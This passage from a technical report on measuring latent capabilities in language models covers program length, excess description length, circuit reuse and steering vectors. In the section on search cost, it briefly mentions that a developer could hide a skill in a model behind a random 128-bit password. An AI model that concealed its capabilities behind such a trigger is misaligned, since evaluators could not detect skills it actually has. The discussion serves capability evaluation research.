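The lengths also depend on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count Python's libraries, including the large ones that run language models. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library, though they did not do so. They prove that switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes every task's complexity by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines. The constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. On a machine without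 Python, this could easily be millions of bits, so 4,358 bits is meaningless as an absolute number, but a comparison between ten thousand bits and ten billion is much more reliable.

### The cost of finding a short program

A program's length does not measure the effort of finding it. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem on each of three passes, so they used up to 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards to choose 208 bits.

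A better search can reduce this effort without shortening the program. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of adapter, with the same small number of values, but replaced reinforcement learning with a method that fits a statistical model to the scores of settings it has tried and uses that model to choose the next ones. For models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this method needed about 2,000 sampled answers on average to pass the accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000, when both were tested by always taking the most likely token.

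In other cases, search may be infeasible. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that finding a prompt of limited length that reaches a given error is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even for a task with a single input and output. The result covers the worst case and does not show that prompts for ordinary models are usually hard to find. But a developer could make one hard to find by training a model to show a skill only after a random 128-bit password. The program that brings out the skill would be very short, yet a stranger who could only guess would need about 10^38 attempts, even though the model already has the skill.

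### Mastery of Go from a short program

Program length can also suggest that a skill is in a model when it is not. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it used one architecture for all three games and was slightly stronger at Go than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero used no records of human games, so a program that produces a superhuman Go player needs only the rules and the learning algorithm. Suppose this takes ten kilobytes of Python, or 80,000 bits, excluding libraries.

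Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that C(T_δ | θ) is never greater than C(T_δ), because a program that can read a model's weights can also ignore them. A program of at most 80,000 bits can play superhuman Go without using a model's weights, so any model can be adapted to superhuman Go within that length, even one with random weights or one trained only on recipes. That length is much less than the 1.2 million bits that Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat as a small program. If a short adaptation were enough to make a skill latent, superhuman Go would be latent in every model.

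Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis avoids this result because it covers only tasks that are complex without a model, and Go is not complex in their sense. But the difference I(T_δ; θ) then has the opposite problem, because a model cannot contain more information about a task than the task's own complexity. Even AlphaZero's trained network therefore contains at most 80,000 bits about playing superhuman Go. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise classical information theory because it seems to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, which they think is clearly wrong.

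As with perfect chess, program length doesn't measure computation done in advance. When playing chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero was the stronger player. Its network judged positions well enough to make up for far less search. Someone who had only the self-play program would have to run the whole training process to get a network that could do this.

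The same problem affects models A and B from the beginning of the report. Python can add two numbers in one line. To do sums in the odd notation, a program needs that line, some code to reverse the digits, and a key showing which letter stands for which digit. If the letters can be any ten of the 26 in the alphabet, the key takes about 44 bits. Neither model makes the program much shorter, so the difference is close to zero for both. The definition therefore does not distinguish A, which could already add, from B, which could not.

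### Counting computation as well as length

Leonid Levin proposed a measure in 1973 that includes running time. It adds the logarithm of the time to the length of the program:

Kt = min { length + log₂(running time) }

In Levin's sum, one more bit of program length counts the same as doubling the running time. This makes sense for a blind search, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. Achille and Soatto (2025) explain in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that a universal search can solve a task in at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best program for it, where ℓ is that program's length. Levin's sum is roughly the logarithm of this total, so it includes the time needed to find the program as well as the time needed to run it.

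Adding the logarithm of the number of steps makes little difference to the conclusion about Go, however. Even if training AlphaZero took 10^24 operations, the logarithm would add only 80 bits to the 80,000. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions, according to *Learning to Play*, and taking one step for each would add only 156 bits.

Achille and Soatto measure what a model has learned by the time it saves. If a computer can check the answers to a task, it can find one without training by trying every possibility. Training data therefore provide no information about such a task by classical measures, but they are valuable because they save time. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits that the data share with the solution. With 20 shared bits, the search could be about a million times faster. Their theory covers only tasks whose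 answers can be checked reliably.

Levin's idea is more useful for comparing prompts. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) adapts it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each run, Pass finds the stopping point that minimises the number of bits needed to specify the right answer given the reasoning so far, plus the logarithm of the compute used. A prompt's value is how much it lowers the median of this sum across runs. A value of three bits means that the model would typically need eight times as much compute to produce the answer without the prompt, and 30 bits means about a billion times as much. A high value suggests that the prompt supplied something important, rather than something the model could nearly have managed without.

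In a small experiment, Pass gave a model with 1.5 billion weights the first step of the solution to each of 12 GSM8K problems. For six of them, the hint had a positive value throughout the range of runs that Pass examined. In five of those six, the hint made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, but it helped by reducing the reasoning the model needed to reach the answer. A measure based only on the immediate probability of the answer would miss this benefit. The method measures a prompt's value for producing one particular answer, but a skill has to work across many questions.

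A hard limit on running time handles Go better than a logarithm does. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within a given number of steps, and look for the one that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. They use the length of that program to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in the data.

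We could put the same kind of limit on task complexity. If a program has to choose each Go move within a minute on a laptop, it has no time for self-play and must already contain good judgement. Such a program is presumably long, but access to AlphaZero's weights would make it short, while the recipe model's weights would hardly help. The reduction in length would then correctly indicate that AlphaZero knows Go and the recipe model doesn't. The result would depend on the time limit, and a computer fast enough to finish the self-play in a minute would make Go a simple task again.

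A time limit doesn't separate A from B, because Python's addition is fast as well as short. To separate them, we have to stop the program from doing the sum itself and let it only prompt the model or change its weights. All the programs in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments work this way, although their definition does not require it. But under this rule the telephone number, at 33 bits, would still look more latent than A's ability to do sums in a notation with a 44-bit key.

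A better measure would compare each model with an untrained network of the same design, under the same restriction. Both A and the untrained network would need the telephone number's 33 bits, so those bits wouldn't affect the comparison. The untrained network would presumably need far more than a 44-bit key to do the sums, and the extra length would measure what A already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiment with random weights comes close to this, but it compares the best scores their methods reached. The untrained network never scored above 1.1%, so it has no program length to compare with the 4,358 bits.

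## How much a model absorbs when it is trained

Nobody can find the shortest program that makes a model do a task, but every training run leaves a record of how quickly the model's predictions improved. Donoway and colleagues convert that record into a number of bits. They explain the conversion using two characters, Alice and Bob.

Alice has fine-tuned a model on 1,000 questions with their answers, and she wants Bob to have the same model. Bob already has the original model, the training code with all its settings, and the questions, but not the answers. Alice could send him the new weights, which might take billions of bits. Instead she sends the answers one at a time and compresses them with the model, as the data programs did, so an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Bob decodes each answer with his copy, then both of them train on it, so their models are still identical when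 they reach the next question. As the models improve, the answers take fewer bits. Alice sends answers only during the first pass through the data, because Bob can repeat the training on answers he already has.

This scheme, called prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), is older than modern neural networks. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier showed in 2018 that it compresses data much more tightly than another method for measuring description length in neural networks, and Voita and Titov applied it to probes in 2020.

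The cost of an answer, −log₂ p, is also the model's loss on it, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Alice's total bill is therefore the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on that answer. Part of the bill pays for things that no amount of training would make predictable, such as an arbitrary choice of wording. Donoway and colleagues remove this part by subtracting the final model's average loss on new examples, once for each example sent. They call what remains the excess description length, or EDL:

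EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L is the final loss on new examples.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples, and its loss starts at 3 bits, drops to 0.2 after the first example and stays there. Only the first example's loss exceeds the final value, by 2.8 bits, so EDL is 2.8 bits. A second run produces an equally good model, but its loss falls steadily from 3 bits to 0.2 over all 1,000 examples. The loss is on average about 1.4 bits above its final value, so EDL is about 1,400 bits.

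The two runs also differ in how EDL changes with dataset size. Each row in this table is a separate run that stops after the stated number of examples, and the slow learner makes no progress after the thousandth example.

| Examples | Fast learner, total bits | Fast learner, bits per example | Slow learner, total bits | Slow learner, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
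| 100 | 2.8 | 0.028 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.0028 | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.00028 | 1,400 | 0.14 |

Donoway and colleagues associate the first pattern, in which EDL per example only falls, with elicitation, and the second, in which it rises before falling, with teaching.

### Totals near zero and below it

EDL is not negative on average, as long as no training step makes the model worse, on average, at predicting new examples. Training that continues long after a model has started to memorise breaks this condition. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with random answers. Each answer takes one bit to encode on the first pass. A model that then memorises all 1,000 answers may become so confident that its loss is 4 bits on each new question, which gives an EDL of about 1,000 − 4,000 = −3,000 bits.

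Random answers should give an EDL near zero if training stops at a sensible point and the model's initial predictions are reasonable, because learning those answers doesn't help with new questions. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how many bits language models needed to encode sequences of random tokens that each contained exactly 704 bits. A small model pretrained on Wikipedia articles needed 1,165 on average, because it predicted the tokens as if they formed text. Training could reduce this by hundreds of bits per sequence merely by teaching the model to stop predicting text, and the reduction would carry over to new random sequences.

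An EDL near zero is also ambiguous. EDL is zero both for a model that could already do the task, with a loss that stays at 0.2 throughout training, and for a model that never learns it, with a loss that stays at 3. A small EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if the model improved a lot.

### What a single answer can reveal

Donoway and colleagues want to explain how one example can elicit a broad skill. They argue that a yes-or-no answer, which has an entropy of at most one bit, can carry many bits about the rule behind the data. They say the mutual information between the answer and the rule can be as large as log₂ m if a learner is considering m equally likely rules. This is wrong because the mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either, so a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit about the rule on average.

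A particular answer can provide more information than the average. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one gives "yes" for a certain input, a "yes" identifies the rule and provides ten bits, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. A "no" eliminates one rule and provides about 0.001 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits. Alice would also need ten bits to send a "yes", so the learner gains no more information about the rule than she sends.

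The formal version of their argument has a related problem. It assumes that the example eliminates all but one rule and that the same number of rules would produce each possible answer. Both can be true only if there are exactly as many possible answers as rules, in which case the entropy of the answer is also log₂ m.

Their explanation of elicitation doesn't need the mistaken claim, because one bit can be useful many times. Suppose a model can do a task in two ways and has no information about which one the user wants. One example supplies the one bit needed to decide. Over 1,000 new questions, the original model would lose one bit on each, or 1,000 in total, while the trained model would lose none. Most answers in language tasks are also longer than "yes" or "no", and a sentence can contain dozens of bits.

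An example can also teach more than the information in its answer, because the protocol gives Bob the questions without counting the information they carry. If Alice always chose the one input for which the rule gives "yes", and Bob knew this, her choice of question would tell him the rule and the answer would add no information. Donoway and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the examples are drawn at random. People who fine-tune a model to get a dangerous skill out of it may well choose their examples more carefully.

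### Tasks with many parts

The pattern for teaching comes from a simple model of a task that consists of K separate facts. Each example shows one fact at random, and a fact that the learner has not yet seen costs Δ extra bits. After n examples, the expected EDL is approximately

KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts at 5 bits each, EDL per example is about a quarter of a bit for a dataset of ten examples. It peaks at 1.5 bits for about 180 examples, when the learner has seen about 83% of the facts, and falls to half a bit at 1,000. Total EDL levels off at 500 bits, or 5 per fact. EDL per example is low for small datasets because EDL includes only what improves performance on new questions, and a learner that has seen only ten facts is still nearly as bad on those as it was at the start.

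The format of the answers can hide this pattern. Suppose the slow learner in the table also has to learn to begin each answer with "The answer is", which takes 5 bits once. These 5 bits make up most of the EDL on small datasets, so EDL per example falls until there are about 60 examples and then rises. Someone with only 60 examples would see only the fall and might conclude that the skill was latent. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the tokens of the answer itself. Teaching the format beforehand should also help.

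Averaging over test questions can also hide rare skills. A rule that saves 10 bits on each question where it applies, but applies to 1% of the questions, improves the average by only 0.1 bits per question. A safety evaluator looking for a narrow skill needs a test in which most questions require that skill.

### The experiments in Bits That Count

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew when training elicited a skill, but rose at first when training taught one. EDL fell almost to zero when they shuffled the answers among the questions, so it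 did not simply reflect the amount of training.

The most informative experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. The experimenters took a task that showed the teaching pattern and first taught the model a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. The task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is much better evidence than a comparison between different tasks, which may differ in difficulty or answer length. It shows that earlier learning can produce the elicitation pattern, although the telephone number is a counterexample to the claim that only earlier learning can.

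The experiments also compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which began to lag behind at an EDL of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and more than 1 bit per trained weight for teaching. An adapter with 10,000 weights would therefore start to lag at 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and above 10,000 bits for teaching.

The threshold may be higher because the adapter is filling up. Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, a common kind that adds a pair of thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. They trained the adapters on random tokens, which a model can learn to predict only by memorizing the sequences. On a small model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. A teaching task that needs more than 1 bit per weight therefore uses a good part of the adapter's capacity.

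Limited capacity cannot explain the lower threshold, because an adapter that holds 0.1 bits per weight uses at most 5% of its capacity. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open. The two thresholds may simply reflect the difference in total EDL. If an elicitation task absorbs 100 bits and a teaching task 10,000, and both need an adapter of about 10,000 weights, the thresholds will be 0.01 and 1 bits per weight. The hundredfold gap between them would then add no evidence for the distinction beyond the difference in total EDL.

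The exact numbers probably also depend on the adapter. For adapters of nearly the same size, Tan and colleagues measured 2.03 bits per weight in attention layers and 3.06 in the layers between them. A set of trained prompt vectors stored 0.19. If that is close to the limit for trained prompts, a threshold above 1 bit per weight could not apply to them.

### Two kinds or the ends of a scale

The model of separate facts produces both the elicitation pattern and the teaching pattern from one formula, so the opposite patterns, the hundredfold difference in thresholds and the reversal after one intervention don't establish that elicitation and teaching are different processes. If a single fact is missing, the first example supplies it and EDL per example falls from then on. If five are missing, EDL per example rises until about the seventh example, and if 10,000 are missing, until about the 18,000th.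 There is no abrupt change between one missing fact and 10,000. An experiment whose smallest dataset had ten examples would miss the rise for five facts, and would show the elicitation pattern for a model that had to learn all five.

EDL per example can fall even when a model learns a great deal. Suppose a model's loss on the nth example is 4/√n bits above the lowest loss it could ever reach, so that it improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Its EDL per example falls from about 0.34 bits at 100 examples to 0.04 at 10,000, but its total EDL rises from 34 bits to nearly 400 and keeps rising. Judging how much a model has learned therefore requires the total as well as the shape of the curve.

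The gap between the thresholds (0.1 to 1 bit per weight) might still mark a natural boundary if few real tasks fell inside it. But clear examples of elicitation and teaching would leave such a gap whether or not a boundary exists, so unclear cases are the useful ones to test. An experimenter could teach different copies of a model a tenth, a quarter and half of the multiplication course, then measure EDL on the same target task. A gradual fall in EDL as teaching increased would favour a single scale, while a sudden drop after a certain amount would favour two kinds, at least for that skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fitted a smooth curve to the number of trained weights, which makes the gradual result seem likelier, though the curve did not cover how much the models knew beforehand.

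### Slow learning counts as learning more

EDL measures a single training run, so a poor choice of settings can inflate it. With a small enough learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), the fast learner in the table might improve as gradually as the slow one. Its EDL would rise from 2.8 bits to 1,400, and the run would look like teaching instead of elicitation, even though the model and data were the same. Most researchers would notice a setting that extreme, but a less extreme one could make a borderline case look like teaching.

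EDL can exceed all the information there was to learn. If a model sees the same ten-digit telephone number 1,000 times and its loss falls steadily from 33 bits to zero, EDL is about 16,500 bits, or 500 times the information in the number. It is therefore safer to treat EDL as an upper estimate of what a model absorbed. Theoretical work also supports this. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the area between the loss curve and the final loss as an estimate of the final model's description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a closely related total is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. A researcher can tighten the estimate by trying several training settings and reporting the lowest EDL among those that reach the same final loss.

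The length of the shortest program, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it, doesn't have this weakness, because it is already the minimum over all methods. Their data programs resemble Alice's message, but they must also encode the questions and the unpredictable part of the answers. They can, however, leave out examples that add nothing new.

EDL handles Go better than program length does. Measured by program length, any model seemed to need almost no new information to learn the game. Suppose a network trains to predict a strong player's moves. A network that has never seen Go will predict thousands of moves poorly before it improves, while AlphaZero's trained network would have to learn little more than the format. EDL distinguishes the two because it depends on what a network can currently predict, not on what an ideal program could compute given enough time.

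EDL also separates models A and B, without the extra rules that program length needed. A's ten answers have at most three letters each, so if A starts by treating all 26 letters as equally likely, encoding them takes at most about 140 bits. If B's excess loss averaged 5 bits over 100,000 examples, its EDL would be 500,000 bits. That is about eight times the number needed to write out the answers to all 8,100 sums, so much of it must reflect slow learning or repetition. But the version of B that adds well and struggles only with chunks of letters could have the same EDL, so relying on EDL would lead to the same error as counting examples.

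The telephone number is still a problem, because with efficient training its EDL is about 33 bits, which may be less than A's EDL for the odd notation. Comparing A with an untrained network would help again, and the comparison is easier with EDL because the untrained network only has to reach the same final loss on enough data. Its EDL should be far larger than A's for sums in the odd notation. The difference should be much smaller for the telephone number, though perhaps not zero, since an untrained network might need more repetitions to learn anything.

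### Reinforcement learning and mechanism

Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, Alice has no list of correct answers to send, because the model trains on answers it produced itself. If Bob used the same random numbers as Alice, he could produce those answers too, and Alice would only have to send the rewards, using at most one bit for each right-or-wrong reward. This limits the length of Alice's message but doesn't measure how much the model absorbed.

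Tan and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using the same adapter on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights. Their measure is almost the opposite of EDL because it counts what the adapter stored about its particular training examples and leaves out what carried over to new ones. On three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77% to roughly 95%. Compared with adapters trained on other sums, the supervised adapters stored about 193 bits specific to their 2,000 examples, and the reinforcement-learning adapters stored about 57. The reinforcement-learning adapters still stored some of this information because the model often produced the right answer by itself, and each reward then reinforced the whole answer.

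In another task, the researchers planted random codes that the model could not work out from its prompt. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of the bits in either. The model never produced a correct eight-digit code, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. For each of the most frequently planted two-digit codes, the model gave 1,536 answers, and at most ten were correct.

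An eight-digit code, much like a telephone number, has to be taught. Supervised examples may contain the answers, but a model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards must produce some right answers itself before it can improve. Its improvement is therefore somewhat better evidence that it already had the skill. This evidence is not conclusive, because rewards for partial progress can lead a model to solutions it had never produced, as they did with the robot puzzles.

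EDL also doesn't show what happened inside the network. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar totals may have very different internal representations. The model that first learned multiplication with an operator sign needed little information for the target task, perhaps because training connected that task to the multiplication the model could already do. Or the earlier training may have left the weights in a state from which the model could quickly learn a second, separate way of multiplying. Both cases could produce the same losses at every step, and only examining the network's internals could tell them apart.

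## Whether training reuses circuits that were already there

Under circuit definitions, a skill was latent if the trained model performs it with circuits that already did the same job before training.

This definition lets us judge a skill part by part. Model A's addition was latent, but the key to the letters was new. The version of B that adds well but has trouble with chunks of letters may also have had latent addition, although we couldn't tell this from its 100,000 examples or its EDL. The definition also correctly counts the telephone number as new, because the network may have had circuits for reciting digits before training, but no part of it stored these ten.

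Researchers look for reuse in four main ways:

- Probing reads some quantity, such as a running total, from a network's internal activity.
- Pruning deletes units or connections to find out which ones a skill depends on.
- Patching copies internal activity from one run or model into another, and checks whether the output changes as expected.
- Steering adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activity while the model runs, and checks whether a behaviour appears.

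A probe may find a quantity the network never uses, and a steering vector may add something the network lacked, so many studies combine several methods.

### Old skills under a thin wrapper

Researchers rarely know which skills a model has before fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial strings of letters. In one experiment, pretraining taught a model to count the a's in a string, and only about one example in 1,000 involved counting b's. Fine-tuning then trained it to count b's, using strings that always had one more b than a. The model could get every example right by counting the a's and adding one.

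That seems to be what the model learned, since it did well on new strings only if they also had one extra b. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back its ability to count a's and lowered its score on b's. A probe could still read the number of a's from its internal activity. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local change a wrapper around the old skill. The model was clearly running on an old circuit, but it still could not count b's, so the reuse is not evidence of a latent ability to count them. Reuse is evidence of a latent skill only if the trained model has the skill.

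Fine-tuning sometimes changed the existing computation. The researchers also wrote a counting program directly into another model's weights, which made the model attend only to a's. Fine-tuning it with a higher learning rate, on strings without the extra-b pattern, changed what it attended to. The learning rate and the data, as well as the original model, can therefore affect whether training reuses a circuit or alters it.

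Jain and colleagues then retrained their models on the original task. When b's had been common enough in pretraining, the ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the wrapper case it took about 3,000. A control model that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. That the wrapper case took a third fewer steps than the control is fairly weak evidence that the skill had survived. The result from deleting neurons is more convincing.

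The difference was larger in models that write simple stories. After fine-tuning to remove plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories. Retraining raised this to 44% after 30 steps and 81% after 300. A control that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but took 3,000 steps to reach 81%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories, too few to make any single comparison reliable. However, the loss followed the same pattern, falling within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

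In these experiments, the models certainly had the skills, and fine-tuning hid them. The results are good evidence that a model can stop showing a skill without losing it, but we can't infer from them where a skill comes from when it first appears during fine-tuning.

### What makes two circuits the same

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines why language models fine-tuned on mathematics become much better at entity tracking, which means following what a text says about each of several things, such as which object is in which box. The study found that mostly the same circuit tracked entities before and after fine-tuning, and in roughly the same way, by following the position of the right item. When the parts that made up this circuit in the original model were run on their own in the fine-tuned models, they tracked entities better than the whole original model did. Most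 of the gain came from handling the information about position better.

This is good evidence of reuse, because a circuit the researchers identified in one model also worked in others. But it also reveals a gap in the definition, since a circuit may do the same job before and after training, yet do it so badly at first that the model lacked the skill in any useful sense.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) comes closer to showing that training builds new circuits. It scores the connections between a network's parts by their influence on the output and treats the top 5% as the circuit. Fine-tuning added connections to the circuit and removed others, mainly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The paper describes the result as a new circuit.

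The two findings may be compatible. If only the top 5% of connections by influence count as the circuit, a connection can drop out just because others became more influential. The list of connections can therefore change while the circuit still does the same job. Training could also change what the circuit does while keeping every connection. The definition requires the circuit to do the same job, which is harder to establish than whether the connections match.

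A circuit can also exist before any ordinary prompt can activate it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Partway through training, the models could draw small blue circles if the researchers altered their internal activity, but normal prompts worked only after substantially more training. Selecting "small" and "blue" through an intervention gives a model little information about how to draw, so the models could probably already combine the two properties, and later training probably enabled normal prompts to trigger that ability. The images were only 32 pixels wide and varied in only a few properties, so it is unclear how often this happens in language models.

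### Steering base models towards reasoning

More recent work applies these methods to reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Their reasoning model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from a stronger model. They ran its reasoning through the base model and recorded the internal activity about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activity to get a steering vector.

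Adding the vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. A vector made from the reasoning model's activity pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). The base model therefore already had a signal that became a cue for backtracking in the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed an existing representation. But if a skill is latent only when its circuits already did the same job, backtracking was a new skill built partly from what was already there. The reasoning model also sometimes backtracked without the signal, so the rest of the mechanism is unknown.

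In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models behave like their trained versions by steering them. They used each trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, then trained a steering vector for each category. The base model wrote the answers, and wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the trained model's activity determined which vector to add.

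Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and trained models on three sets of mathematics problems. Across four distilled models, it closed a reported 11%, although the individual results average about 8%. The clearest comparison is between two models that started from Qwen2.5-32B. The scores are percentages.

| Training method | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model |
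|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH-500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
| Distillation | MATH-500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones. Ward and colleagues' result fits this conclusion, because steering recovered none of the same distilled model's gain on average. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distillation could also mean their method failed to find good enough vectors.

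The trained model read every problem and chose the vectors, so the 76% does not show how well the base model could reason without help. If 12% of the tokens in a 500-token answer each receive one of 15 vectors, the choices can carry about 230 bits. Specifying the final answer to a school mathematics problem takes perhaps 15 bits. These estimates do not support Venhoff and colleagues' argument that such occasional steering contains too little information to produce correct answers by itself.

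Their control experiments are more informative. Random vectors made the base model worse than no steering, so the vectors themselves clearly matter. Choosing the categories at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, but that would also happen if the trained model's choices had contained hints about the answer. A stronger test would be to choose the vectors based on the base model's own activity.

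A vector that stays the same for every question cannot pass on such hints. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used such vectors in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. They recorded how a model's activity differed between prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked only for the answer, and converted the difference into a steering vector for a model of another size. A vector from Gemma-2-2B raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 3.0% to 60.1%. The smaller model scored only 13.3% even with a step-by-step prompt, so its vector can hardly have contained the skill. The larger model scored 66.6% with such a prompt, which is further evidence that it could already do the reasoning. A vector from the larger model raised the smaller one's accuracy only from 5.8% to 9.5%.

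Their vectors for mathematical reasoning are harder to interpret because they come from the difference between a base model and its trained version, so they may contain some of what the model learned in training. One vector from the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 models raised the 14-billion-weight base model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 61.1% to 71.3%. This was higher than the 67.8% scored by the larger model's own trained version, but that is a weak comparison because the trained 4-billion-weight model scored 75.6%.

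*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested how well Llama-3.1-8B could judge its own answers. Even before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance, with uncertainty measured by the probabilities it gave to the answer options in a separate run. Fine-tuning improved the match, even when the model was trained only to choose between answering a question and handing it over. This suggests that stating confidence and deciding whether to answer use the same internal signal. Interventions on the relevant activity changed the model's stated confidence but had little effect on its accuracy.

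*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a result that looks more like teaching. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.73 afterwards. But before fine-tuning the models stated their confidence in words, and afterwards a probe read it from their internal activity, so part of the increase may come from the probe. Training the same kind of probe on the original models, with their weights frozen, would show how much.

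### Old parts in a new arrangement

Nearly all learning reuses something the network already had. A model that learns chess from written games reads them with existing circuits for letters and numbers, but that does not make its chess ability latent. Setting a minimum percentage of reused parts would not help much, since 95% of the parts might be old while the other 5% do everything specific to chess. A capability is even harder to classify when all its parts are old and only their arrangement is new.

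Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, created a case like this with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering the characters. They gave the functions meaningless names and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each one by name. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on pairs, in which one function acts on the output of another, and rewarded only correct final strings. The test used functions that appeared in none of these pairs.

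The model's score rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions had no such effect. It brought the model to about 90% on single functions, but the score on pairs stayed below 25%. A model that gets each function right 90% of the time should get about 81% of pairs right if it applies one function after the other, so this model must have lacked something besides the functions themselves. The training method also mattered, since fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to pairs brought it to only 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning.

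Yuan and colleagues call the result a new skill because the model systematically combines existing abilities to solve problems it could not solve before. Alternatively, the model may have learned to work through nested functions from computer code in its pretraining data. The first stage of the experiment, which taught only single functions, may then have suppressed this habit, and training on pairs would have restored it. After this training, a model that knew the basic operations of a number puzzle also reached 35% on harder versions of the puzzle, which fits either explanation. Prompting the model to start with the innermost function and write down each result would help decide between them.

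Other experiments also found that practising skills separately is often not enough for a model to combine them. After reinforcement learning, models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but mostly failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part problems to training raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on three-part problems from 40% to 69%.

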